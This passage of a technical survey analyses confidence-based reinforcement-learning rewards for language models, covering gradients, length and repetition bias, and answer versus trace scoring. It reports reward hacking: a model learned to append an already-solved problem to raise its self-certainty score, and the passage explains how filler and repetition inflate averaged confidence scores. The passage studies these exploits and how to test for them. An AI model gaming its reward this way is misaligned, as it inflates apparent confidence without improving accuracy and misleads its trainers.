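
These logit gradients apply when training differentiates the score itself, a method that Zhao and colleagues tried separately. Reinforcement learning normally treats the reward as a fixed number attached to a finished response. If π(y) is the probability of response y and r(y) is its reward, the basic policy-gradient method moves the parameters in the direction of r(y) ∇log π(y), averaged over sampled responses. This makes responses with high rewards more probable. The algorithm does not calculate how the parameters affect the reward, and the effect of this omission depends on the score.

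With the unnormalized log-probability as the reward, the omission makes no difference. The average reward is Σ π(y) log π(y), the negative trajectory entropy. Its full gradient is:

∇ Σ π log π = Σ (∇π) log π + Σ ∇π

The last sum is zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to one for any parameters. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the other sum equals E[log π(y) ∇log π(y)], which is the policy-gradient update. Agarwal and colleagues' log-probability reward therefore follows the exact gradient of trajectory entropy, even though one response's log-probability is a poor estimate of that entropy. For a single-token response, the average update to logit k is pₖ(log pₖ + H), the same as the entropy gradient above.

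The chain rule makes the summed token entropy look like an equivalent reward, since its average is the same. Its full gradient is:

∇E[r] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

The last term describes how the parameters change the entropies along a given response. An algorithm that holds the reward constant drops this term, even though it is not zero. In the extreme case of a one-token response, all samples have the same token entropy because they come from the same distribution, so every group-relative advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The log-probability reward does differ between samples, and it pushes the model toward the more probable token.

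For longer responses, a token-entropy reward still trains the model, but indirectly, by changing which earlier tokens it chooses. Suppose the next-token distribution has an entropy of 0.2 nats after "so" and 1.0 after "well". The reward teaches the model to write "so" more often. On average, it does not change the two later distributions, although updates from small groups will change them at random, and the update to the earlier choice may affect them through shared parameters. The same is true of self-certainty, so the Intuitor method mostly trains the model to choose tokens that lead to contexts where it is already confident.

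Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, T, leaves a small extra term. The update follows the gradient of the average mean log-probability minus the average of 1/T, so it slightly favours longer responses. The 1/T term matters for answers of a few tokens, but for a thousand-token solution it is about 0.001, compared with mean log-probabilities of a few tenths of a nat.

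When the reward is the sequence probability π(y), the average reward is Σ π(y)². The gradient of this sum is 2 Σ π ∇π, or 2 E[π(y) ∇log π(y)], which is twice the policy-gradient update. Training on this reward therefore maximizes the sum of squared probabilities, the quantity that Li and colleagues derived from majority voting. By the same steps, training on a reward equal to the total probability of a response's answer, summed over all traces that lead to it, maximizes the sum of squared answer probabilities.

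| Reward, held constant | What the average update increases |
|---|---|
| Sample log-probability | Negative trajectory entropy |
| Mean log-probability | Average mean log-probability − average of 1/T |
| Sequence probability | ½ Σ π(y)², summed over responses |
| Answer probability over all traces | ½ Σ π(a)², summed over answers a |
| Token entropy or self-certainty | Probability of responses with confident positions; no direct effect on the distributions at those positions |

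These results hold for the plain policy gradient with samples drawn at a temperature of 1. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the step size for each question. The effect is greatest for sequence probability. Among eight long rollouts, the most probable one is often many orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. After division, its advantage is about 2.6 and the others' are about −0.4, as if the reward were 1 for the top rollout and 0 for the others. If the code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, the advantages may instead vanish.

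### One formula for most of the scores

He and colleagues fit most of these rewards into one formula based on cross-entropy. The cross-entropy H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ is the average surprisal under p of tokens drawn from another distribution q, which they call the anchor. Their general reward is:

r = ψ( (σ/|I|) Σᵢ H(qᵢ, pᵢ) )

The sum runs over a set I, which contains either the token positions of a response or a single distribution over final answers. The sign σ is +1 or −1, and ψ is an increasing function. Most of the differences between the scores come from the choice of anchor. At the second position of "so five cents", the cross-entropy with a uniform anchor is 1.900 nats, which equals self-certainty plus log V. With the model's own distribution as the anchor, it is 1.013 nats, which is the token entropy. With an anchor that puts all its probability on "five", the drawn token, it is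 0.916 nats, which is that token's negative log-probability.

| Reward | Anchor | Sign σ | Transformation ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Uniform over tokens | +1 | Subtract log V |
| Token entropy | The model's own distribution | −1 | None |
| Mean log-probability | All on the sampled token | −1 | None |
| Sequence probability | All on the sampled token | −1 | Multiply by length, then exponentiate |
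| Answer probability over all traces | All on the response's answer | −1 | Exponentiate |
| Majority vote | All on the response's answer | −1 | Exponentiate |

He and colleagues label the fifth row "semantic entropy", but their formula gives the probability of one answer, not the entropy over answers. For the majority vote, they replace the answer distribution with a sharpened version that, in the limit, puts all the probability on the most likely answer.

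The formula shows what the scores have in common, but it doesn't fit them all equally well. He and colleagues describe ψ as preserving the order of responses, but for sequence probability ψ depends on each response's length, so sequence probability can rank two responses in the opposite order from mean log-probability. The framework also leaves out the top-two gap, although He and colleagues list it among the confidence rewards. Kang and colleagues' sum of squares and distributional perplexity don't fit in any obvious way either, because both transform each position before averaging.

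### Does every score sharpen the model?

He and colleagues use the framework to argue that all these rewards lead to sharpening. They begin with the policy that would result if the rewards stayed fixed and training fully balanced them against a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy:

π*(y) ∝ π(y) exp(r(y)/β)

If the reward is the unnormalized log-probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is π(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. With β = 1, two responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would move to 0.69 and 0.31. For mean log-probability, the power is 1 + 1/(βT), where T is the response's length. Both rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences. The derivation restarts from the current policy at each step, so β acts like an inverse step size rather than a lasting pull toward the original model. The default training runs in He et al. used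 no KL penalty.

The paper proves convergence to a single answer only for the majority vote. For the other rewards with σ = −1, it gives a proof sketch that assumes reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that a more probable response always gets a higher reward than a less probable one. The difference in reward then makes the more probable response even more probable, and the cycle repeats.

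The sketch excludes self-certainty because, in the formula for π*, self-certainty multiplies a response's probability by a factor that doesn't depend on which tokens the model sampled. A response with improbable tokens at several positions where the model is confident can therefore get a high reward and still be very unlikely.

However, the property also fails for some of the rewards that the sketch is supposed to cover. The one-token responses "ten" and "five" have different probabilities but the same token entropy. Mean log-probability can favour the less probable of two responses when their lengths differ, and the majority vote gives the same reward to every response with the winning answer. He and colleagues work through only sequence probability and the majority vote, and for the vote they compare a response only with those that reach other answers. The argument also works for unnormalized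 log-probability, but not for token entropy.

For self-certainty, they argue informally that rewarding distance from a uniform distribution must favour peaked distributions. The covariance result above supports this for software that differentiates the score at a single position, but it doesn't cover self-certainty as a fixed reward. When they trained on self-certainty with a sampling temperature of 1.2, token entropy remained persistently high, and training settled down only at 1.0. Experiments often show sharpening under self-certainty, but there is still no general proof that it must occur.

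### "Mode-seeking" and "mode-covering"

Zhao and colleagues call self-certainty mode-seeking and entropy mode-covering. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who reward low entropy, use the same labels when they compare their method with Intuitor. The mathematics doesn't support the conclusion a reader might draw from these labels, that an entropy reward keeps several options open while self-certainty settles on one.

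The terms "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" come from fitting one distribution to another by minimizing a divergence. Suppose the target has two peaks and the model can form only one. Minimizing KL(target || model) heavily penalizes the model for giving almost no probability to outcomes where the target has high probability, so the model spreads over both peaks, which is mode-covering. Minimizing KL(model || target) penalizes the model for putting probability where the target has little, so it concentrates on one peak, which is mode-seeking. With the uniform distribution as the target, self-certainty is KL(target || model), so standard usage would reverse the labels and call self-certainty mode-covering.

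The standard labels, mode-seeking and mode-covering, also do not apply directly, because these rewards maximize the divergence instead of minimizing it. A uniform distribution has no peaks to seek or cover, and minimizing either divergence would make the model uniform. The two rewards differ in how many leading tokens the model can keep while its score increases. Negative entropy reaches its maximum only when a single token has all the probability, whereas self-certainty can increase without limit while two tokens remain tied. For example, self-certainty is 9.3 nats for a distribution with two probabilities of 0.5 and two probabilities of one in a billion, compared with 2.08 for distribution A. The entropy reward is therefore closer to mode-seeking than self-certainty is.

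Even that description would be loose, since small steps along either gradient increase the most probable outcome's lead over the second most probable. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with the supposedly mode-covering entropy reward, the small Qwen model ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt.

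## Length and repetition

Sampled responses to the same question often differ in length, and some repeat phrases. Length and repetition can both change a confidence score without changing how likely the answer is to be correct. The size and direction of the change depend on whether the score sums or averages over tokens and on how predictable the extra text is.

### Sums, averages and filler

Products of token probabilities and sums of log-probabilities favour shorter responses. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to every token it writes, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.000027. The longer response scores about 13,000 times lower, even though the model was equally confident at every position. To match the shorter response, it would need a probability of about 0.99 at every position.

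Averaging removes this effect, since both responses have a mean log-probability of −0.105. However, averages favour filler. Take 100 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, and add 100 easy tokens at 0.05 nats, such as a restatement of the question. The sum rises from 50 to 55 nats, so the response looks less confident. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.275, so it looks much more confident, although the reasoning is the same. In general, adding m tokens with an average score of f to n tokens with an average score of s changes the mean to:

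s + (m / (n + m)) (f − s)

The mean always moves toward the filler's own value, and with enough filler it ends up close to it.

The table extends the example to other scores, assuming that the log-probabilities match the entropies and self-certainty averages 17 nats in the reasoning and 20 in the filler.

| Score | 100 tokens of reasoning | With 100 similar tokens | With 100 filler tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
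| Token entropy, sum | 50 | 100 | 55 |
| Token entropy, mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Sample log-probability | −50 | −100 | −55 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Self-certainty, sum | 1,700 | 3,400 | 3,700 |
| Self-certainty, mean | 17 | 17 | 18.5 |

Unlike total log-probability, which can only fall as tokens are added, total self-certainty can only rise. Code that sums self-certainty instead of averaging it would therefore reward longer outputs, whatever the added text says.

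A small amount of filler can change a ranking. Kang and colleagues show two responses to a GSM8K question about the price of 16 glasses, a correct one with a self-certainty of 17.81 and an incorrect one with 17.13. If filler scored 20, the incorrect response would overtake the correct one after gaining 32 filler tokens for every 100 it already had. The correct response also gives its solution twice, first in numbered steps and then as a summary in the required format, and this repetition may account for part of its lead.

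Filler in the reasoning affects the answer's probability only by changing the context, but the answer's own length still affects it because the token probabilities are multiplied. If each token has probability 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.9 and a ten-token answer scores about 0.35.

### Why repeated text looks confident

Repetition is an especially effective filler because a language model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) showed this with GPT-2 Large in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. When they repeated the phrase "I don't know", its probability rose with each copy. The same happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

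"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" examines why searching for the most probable continuation produces poor text. The output tended to repeat itself, in one case giving the name of a Mexican university over and over. Text written by people has a higher perplexity than this output, and its token probabilities vary much more from word to word. Very high likelihood was a known warning sign of degenerate text years before anyone used it as a reward for reasoning.

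Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated single sentences up to 100 times and recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles assigned to every token in each copy. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. Sentences that were more probable to begin with reached high probabilities faster, but even strings of random words became predictable.

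Models probably learn to repeat themselves from their training text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in a pretraining corpus and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model that learns to predict such text learns this pattern too, and larger models learn it better. Much of this copying is useful, as when a solution to an equation repeats the same terms from line to line, but a confidence score cannot distinguish this from a repetitive loop.

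Models can also start to loop when they are uncertain about the next token. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes earlier evidence of this, especially in smaller models, and notes that recent models still do it. The repeated text then gets high confidence scores on most measures, even though uncertainty led to it.

Suppose a model writes the same 20-token sentence ten times, with a mean log-probability per token of −0.5 the first time, −0.1 the second time and −0.01 each time after that. Over all ten copies, the mean is −0.068 and the sum is −13.6. A summed score therefore ranks the repeated text slightly below a response that stops after one sentence (−10), but far above 200 tokens of ordinary reasoning with a mean of −0.5 (−100).

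### Kang and colleagues' tests

Kang and colleagues checked whether confidence varies with length in ordinary samples. They drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a set of maths questions released after the model, and plotted each confidence measure against response length in characters. Longer responses tended to have higher confidence under every measure except self-certainty, which showed little relation to length.

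All the measures in this test were averages or equivalent to averages, so the bias toward long responses can't come from summing. The longer responses must have contained a larger share of predictable tokens. Kang and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues, who found that perplexity falls as a text gets longer when top-p sampling uses a low threshold.

Their second test used the competition-maths samples described earlier, from Level 4 of MATH, the second-hardest of its five levels. Perplexity gave disproportionately high confidence to responses that contained no answer, while self-certainty gave them low confidence. Kang and colleagues attribute missing answers to repetition, stopping early, and long reasoning that ignores the requested format. Repetition would lower perplexity for the reasons above.

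It is less clear why self-certainty did better. One possibility is that it depends mostly on improbable tokens, so a loop with a highly probable next token may not score high if the other tokens share the remaining probability fairly evenly. Kang and colleagues did not test this. They also plotted all the no-answer responses together, so the result does not show that self-certainty is low for loops in particular. Where a program can extract the answer, a user can discard responses without one, as Kang and colleagues did in their selection experiments on LiveBench-Math. This is not possible for essays or other open-ended tasks.

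Kang and colleagues conclude from the length test that a model cannot manipulate self-certainty by writing longer but meaningless reasoning. Zhao and colleagues cite the lower length bias as a reason to use self-certainty as a reward. The evidence is too limited to support Kang and colleagues' conclusion, because it comes from one model and mainly one benchmark. The plot also covers the whole benchmark, while selection and training compare responses to the same question.

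A more basic problem is that ordinary samples contain little deliberate filler. A response may be long because the problem needed more steps or because the model took a roundabout route. Easy steps raise the average and hard steps lower it, so their effects can cancel out. The lack of a correlation is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model adds only easy text. By the formula above, mean self-certainty rises whenever the added text has higher self-certainty than the rest of the response. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a fixed scorer, it learned to add such text by appending an extra problem that was already solved.

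### Tests on long-reasoning models

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested filler directly in *U-Space*. They asked Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google, 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded the answers it gave without reasoning. They then inserted a counting sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on) before the same answers, in 100 lengths up to 20,000 tokens, and rescored the whole text. At each length, they checked that the answer was still the model's most probable continuation.

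The summed negative log-probability rose steadily because each number added a little surprisal. The mean negative log-probability, mean token entropy and self-certainty all moved toward their values for the highly predictable counting sequence. The counting text therefore diluted self-certainty as it did the other averages, even though self-certainty stayed roughly flat across lengths in Kang and colleagues' samples. The probability of the first token, which does not depend on later text, stayed nearly constant.

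Braun and colleagues also tested how much of each score's usefulness comes from length. They took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, graduate-level subjects and olympiad maths, and sampled one response per question in each of three runs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A useless score gets 50%. They then sorted the responses into ten groups by length and recalculated AUROC within each group. The table gives the results before and after matching by length. In the first row, shorter responses count as more confident.

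| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 70.1 → 52.1 | 67.7 → 52.7 | 67.8 → 52.3 |
| Token entropy, mean | 68.3 → 66.1 | 72.8 → 68.9 | 60.8 → 62.6 |
| Mean log-probability | 67.9 → 65.5 | 72.6 → 68.4 | 60.2 → 61.9 |
| Self-certainty | 67.8 → 56.1 | 72.2 → 69.1 | 60.8 → 62.4 |

On Gemma 4, self-certainty lost most of its value after matching for length, while entropy lost little. On the other two models, the three confidence scores behaved alike. Self-certainty is therefore not always independent of length. However, most of these comparisons are between different questions, so they mix the effects of length and difficulty.

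In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) compared responses to the same question, using 16 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to each of 500 problems from MATH500 and GSM8K. The confidence score came from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) and resembles self-certainty, but it uses only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. *Deep Think with Confidence* argues that when confidence is averaged over a whole response, a few very confident tokens can mask weak passages. One of its remedies is to average over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keep the lowest result.

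Scoring a response by its lowest window brings back a penalty for length, because a longer response has more chances to contain a low-confidence stretch. Within a question, the score's rank correlation with length was −0.53 on MATH500 and −0.75 on GSM8K. Preferring the shortest response gave an AUROC of 0.715 on MATH500, compared with 0.585 for the score. The two were about equal on GSM8K. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, its AUROC was 0.486 on MATH500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, no better than chance. The AUROC of the plain average over the response also fell to about chance.

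Only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both correct and incorrect answers to compare, so the estimates are imprecise, especially for MATH500. Mallappa also did not test entropy, log-probability or full-vocabulary self-certainty. Still, longer responses had lower confidence in Mallappa's study, the opposite of what Kang and colleagues found with most of their measures. One likely reason is that reasoning models often stop to reconsider. Mallappa found that confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and took about 50 tokens to recover, and that incorrect responses contained more of these words per thousand tokens.

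Long responses sampled from a reasoning model may have low average confidence because they contain more hesitation, yet adding filler such as a counting sequence to any one of them would still raise its average.

A correlation with length is not necessarily a fault in a confidence measure. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, argue that length indicates how reliable an answer is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 for length alone on MATH-500 across eight models. The average was almost the same for models with and without special training in reasoning. Some of this predictive power probably reflects difficulty, since hard problems lead to longer responses and more errors.

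A score that partly measures length may still be useful for selection, although counting tokens would be simpler. It is riskier as a reward, because a model can change the length of its responses far more easily than their accuracy. Averaging the score over length doesn't prevent this. Jin and colleagues averaged all four of their confidence rewards this way, and responses still shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer.

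### How to test a score

The evidence supports running two tests before training, one on natural samples and one on edited responses. The first needs at least 16 responses, sampled at the temperature planned for training, to each of 100 or more questions. The rank correlation between score and length in tokens is computed separately for each question, then averaged across questions. When there is no true correlation, the estimate from one question with 16 samples has a standard error of about 0.26, and averaging over 100 questions reduces this to about 0.03.

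Pooling responses across questions can give the correlation between length and confidence the wrong sign. If an easy question has short, confident responses and a hard one has long, unconfident responses, the pooled correlation is negative even if the longer responses to each question are the more confident ones. It also helps to repeat the calculation without responses that reached the token limit, since these all have the same length and may be loops.

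If correct answers are available for a test set, Mallappa's adjustment separates the score from length. It subtracts each question's average from the score and from the logarithm of the length, then fits one straight line across all questions to predict the centered score from the centered log length. It then calculates AUROC from the residuals. The adjusted AUROC should be reported with the unadjusted one and the AUROC of length alone, because length can carry real information.

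For the second test, take finished responses, insert extra text before the final answer, and run the result through the model once to rescore it. Nothing needs to be sampled again. Useful insertions include:

- a counting sequence, as in Braun and colleagues' test
- a restatement of the question
- a short, solved problem, the exploit that Zhao and colleagues observed
- the last sentence of the reasoning, repeated 1, 3, 10 and 30 times, which adapts Xu and colleagues' method

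The test should include several lengths of each insertion, and the final answer should remain the model's most probable continuation. It should also include versions with some or all of the reasoning deleted, because confidence rewards can shorten responses too.

Group-relative advantages divide by the standard deviation of scores within a group, so the effect of a change in score depends on its size relative to that spread. Suppose eight responses to a question have a mean entropy of about 0.5 nats with a standard deviation of 0.05. Adding filler at 0.05 nats then improves an average response by one standard deviation if the filler is an eighth of the original length, or 125 tokens for a 1,000-token solution. The score is easy to exploit if an insertion of that size would move an average response to the top of its group.

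It takes more filler to raise a response's mean log-probability than to improve its entropy or self-certainty score, because only mean log-probability includes the low probability of the first filler token. Suppose that token has a log-probability of −10 and each later filler token has −0.05. Adding 20 filler tokens to 100 tokens at −0.5 lowers the mean slightly, to −0.508, but adding 100 raises it to −0.325.

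The rescoring test shows which edits raise the score, but not whether the model will learn to make them in training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the model sometimes samples, and a model may never count to 20,000 in the middle of a solution. Ordinary rollouts are much more likely to include a restated question or a repeated sentence, so a large gain from either is more concerning.

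## Scoring the final answer or the whole reasoning

A confidence score can cover every token of a response or only some of them. Token probabilities in the reasoning trace measure how predictable each step was given the earlier ones, while those in the final answer measure how probable that answer is given the finished trace. The same response can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other.

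### Choosing the tokens

Most of the rewards in He and colleagues' framework are computed over the whole response, so they don't require separating the reasoning from the answer. The answer hardly affects an average over all tokens. For example, five answer tokens in a response of 1,000 tokens carry 0.5% of the weight.

A user can give the ending more weight by splitting the response into equal chunks and scoring only the last one, or by scoring a fixed number of final tokens. A fixed number works badly when lengths vary. In Mallappa's samples, 44% of the MATH500 responses that reached an answer, and 75% of those for GSM8K, were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so a tail of that length would have covered them completely.

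Tokens can also be chosen by their own scores rather than by position. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a method for evaluating models on their most confident responses, uses only the 10% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The rationale is that these tokens hold most of the model's uncertainty, while many high-probability tokens are generic. The selection made little difference in this case, as rankings based on the mean log-probability of the full trace had a correlation of 0.983 with those based on the selected tokens.

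To score only the answer, a program must first find it in the response. If the prompt asks for the answer in a marked place, such as a LaTeX box, the program can take the text in the last box. Otherwise, it can use van Niekerk and colleagues' method, which asks the model to restate its answer and then searches the response for that text. The program must then convert the matching characters into token positions, and it should include any token that is only partly inside the match, such as one that combines a dollar sign with a digit.

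If the answer occurs several times, the user has to choose which occurrence to score. The last is usually the easiest to predict because the model can copy it from the earlier ones. The first is closer to the point where the model settled on the answer, but it may be a guess that the model later dropped.

Sometimes no final answer can be found in a response. In Mallappa's experiment, 17.7% of the MATH500 responses and 4.0% of the GSM8K responses reached the 8,192-token limit before finishing. The text search can also fail because the model words its answer differently the second time. Scoring these responses as zero has a large effect on training. If seven rollouts have answer probabilities near 0.98 and the eighth has no answer, the eighth gets a group-relative advantage of −2.6 and the others get about +0.4 each, almost regardless of the differences among them. The reward then mostly trains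 the model to finish in the right format. Leaving unfinished responses out of the update avoids this, but then the model is not penalized for failing to finish. Substituting a whole-response score would mix two scales within one group.

### One trace or many

Suppose 60% of a model's traces lead to answer A and 40% to answer B. After each trace, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer the trace reached and 0.01 to the other. Every response then appears to have 99% confidence, but the model's overall probability of A, averaged over traces, is only 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

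The entropy of the overall answer distribution is 0.674 nats, but only 0.056 nats remain once a trace is complete. The other 0.618 nats come from uncertainty about which trace the model will sample, so a score computed after one trace cannot measure them.

An estimate of A's overall probability must also score A after the traces that reached B. Averaging each response's probability for its own answer would give 0.99 again. The extra scoring is hardly worth the effort in this example, because with eight traces it gives a standard error of 0.170, compared with 0.173 for counting how many responses answer A. Averaging probabilities helps more when traces often end without settling the answer.

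When all the responses in a group score about 0.99, the scores provide almost no useful training signal, but a group-relative advantage can hide this. If half the rollouts score 0.991 and half score 0.989, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so meaningless differences affect the model as much as large ones. The averaged probability does separate the two answers, at 0.598 and 0.402, but it favours A whether or not A is correct.

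### Why a wrong trace makes its answer look certain

In the bat-and-ball problem, a trace might end by mistakenly subtracting a dollar from $1.10 to get ten cents. The model then assigns the answer "ten cents" a high probability because it only has to repeat what it has just written. That probability indicates that the answer follows from the trace, but the trace can still be wrong.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and measured how well several scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual maths questions. The first two columns show results for the same model with and without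 a prompt to reason, and the third shows results for a version trained for reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one response | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Answer probability, one trace | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Token entropy of the answer | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| Negative log-probability of each response's own answer, averaged over ten samples | 0.440 | 0.279 | 0.036 |
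| Share of ten samples that agree with the majority | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate, but it made the answer's token probabilities much less useful as a confidence measure. Sampling ten responses did not help when the score used only each response's probability for its own answer. Reasoning made agreement between responses more informative, except on a task of identifying pet breeds, where agreement became less useful. On one expert-level benchmark, the averaged log-probability of the reasoning-trained model improved, contrary to the general pattern.

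Welch and colleagues tested the explanation on 3,900 responses whose traces mentioned the final answer, all to general-knowledge questions about images. They masked every mention in the trace and rescored the same answer. The rejection ratio for answer probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Answers that the trace mentioned more often also had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. The evidence is weaker for maths, where masking random tokens caused a large drop in ranking quality, perhaps because it broke the calculation.

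These tests compare answers to different questions, whereas selection and training compare responses to the same question. They also involve images, although text-only models show a similar effect. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning makes language models more confident in the options they choose, especially when those options are wrong. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. But they studied confidence stated in words. A model that has explored alternatives can express doubt about an answer even when it assigns that answer's tokens a probability close to 1.

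### Which tokens track accuracy

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing which tokens to score in RENT, their entropy-based training method. These included the first chunk of the response, the last chunk, the last ten tokens, random tokens, everything after an equals sign, and the final answer with or without its earlier occurrences. For each choice, they measured the correlation between negative entropy and accuracy on three datasets before training.

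Most choices of which part to score gave a positive correlation. It was much higher for the last chunk than for the first, and low for both versions of the answer-only score. The paper's introduction instead describes the correlation as strongest "especially" at the tokens of the final answer. The detailed results support scoring the end of the response but not the answer alone. This fits Welch and colleagues' explanation, because the last chunk also contains the final steps of the calculation, where the model may still be unsure.

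The test measured only a correlation, and RENT does not apply the result in its reward, which averages entropy over all tokens. RENT's accuracy gains are therefore evidence for scoring the whole response. They do not show that training on the last chunk would work better.

Training on the last chunk could also be easier to exploit. If a model adds 111 highly predictable tokens to the end of a 1,000-token response, they fill the last tenth and determine its score, but they make up only 10% of a whole-response average.

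A correlation between confidence and correctness measured before training may not last. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at selected "critical" tokens during reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. Entropy started at about 1.6 and fell for both correct and incorrect rollouts, but it fell faster for the incorrect ones, so by the end the model was more confident at these tokens when it was wrong.

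### Training on the answer's probability gap

Van Niekerk and colleagues train on answer confidence in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (RLSF). It has four steps:

1. For each question, take the ten most probable first tokens and extend each one greedily into a full response.
2. Find the answer in each response and average the gap between the two largest token probabilities over the answer's tokens.
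3. Pair the responses to each question, treating the one with the larger gap as preferred, and train a separate reward model on these pairs.
4. Train the language model with the reward model's scores, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

A frozen copy of the language model produces the responses and their gaps, so the model in training can't raise its reward just by becoming more certain of its answers, as it can when the algorithm recomputes confidence at every step. It could still learn to exploit errors in the reward model.

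The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error before and after training. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, so lower is better. MultiArith contains arithmetic word problems, and the last two rows show results on multiple-choice tests.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (DeepSeek-distilled), GSM8K | 53.7% → 58.6% | 42.9 → 41.9 |
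| Qwen2.5-7B (DeepSeek-distilled), MultiArith | 79.4% → 78.1% | 20.8 → 18.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% → 88.1% | 12.2 → 12.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% → 98.8% | 7.4 → 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% → 97.0% | 16.1 → 5.1 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% → 61.1% | 25.1 → 19.6 |

On GSM8K, the trained models used one response per question and came close to or matched the accuracy of generating ten responses and choosing the one with the largest gap, which was 58.5% for Qwen and 89.2% for Gemma. The training algorithm also mattered. With direct preference optimization, which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, accuracy fell below its starting value in all four maths comparisons.

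The results show that answer confidence can be a useful training signal, at least for models of up to seven billion parameters. Van Niekerk and colleagues did not train on a whole-response score for comparison, so the results don't show that answer confidence is better than trace confidence.

Averaging probabilities over the answer tokens can hide the model's uncertainty about the only token that matters. Suppose an answer is "12 dollars per week", with a probability of 0.05 for "12" and 0.99 for each of the other three tokens. The arithmetic mean is 0.755, while the geometric mean is 0.469 and the product is 0.049. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same problem in training on the probabilities of reference answers. Easy tokens can dominate an arithmetic mean, so that trivial or even empty traces are rewarded, and some of the paper's training runs collapsed. The geometric mean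 was more robust because one very improbable token lowers the whole reward.

### The shape of entropy over time

Other methods score the trace but try to use more than its average. *EDIS* introduces the Entropy Dynamics Instability Score, which is meant to detect unstable reasoning. It counts two kinds of spike in the sequence of token entropies H₁, H₂ and so on:

- A burst occurs at position t if entropy is higher w tokens later by more than a threshold, Hₜ₊w − Hₜ > τ_b.
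- A rebound occurs at position t if entropy exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than another threshold, Hₜ − min(H₁, …, Hₜ₋₁) > τ_r.

The score is half the total number of spikes, multiplied by one plus the variance of the entropies. Lower scores are better. In one pair of examples, a correct response scored 7.9 and an incorrect one 110.8, a ratio of 14, while their mean entropies were 0.16 and 0.57 nats, a ratio of 3.6.

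On 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the new instability score had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. Of the 10% of responses with the best instability scores, 91.1% were correct, compared with 61.0% of the 10% with the best mean entropy. Using the instability score to weight a vote among 16 responses per problem gave 60.6% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for self-certainty, 50.9% for mean entropy and 46.2% for an unweighted vote.

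The formula in *EDIS* casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the way entropy changes matters more than its average. Most responses contain a nearly certain token early on, so the lowest earlier entropy soon approaches zero. From then on, the rebound count is just the number of tokens with entropy above τ_r, regardless of their order. The burst count depends on order, but it compares only two positions and does not check for a steady rise between them. Both counts are totals, not rates, so longer responses tend to score worse.

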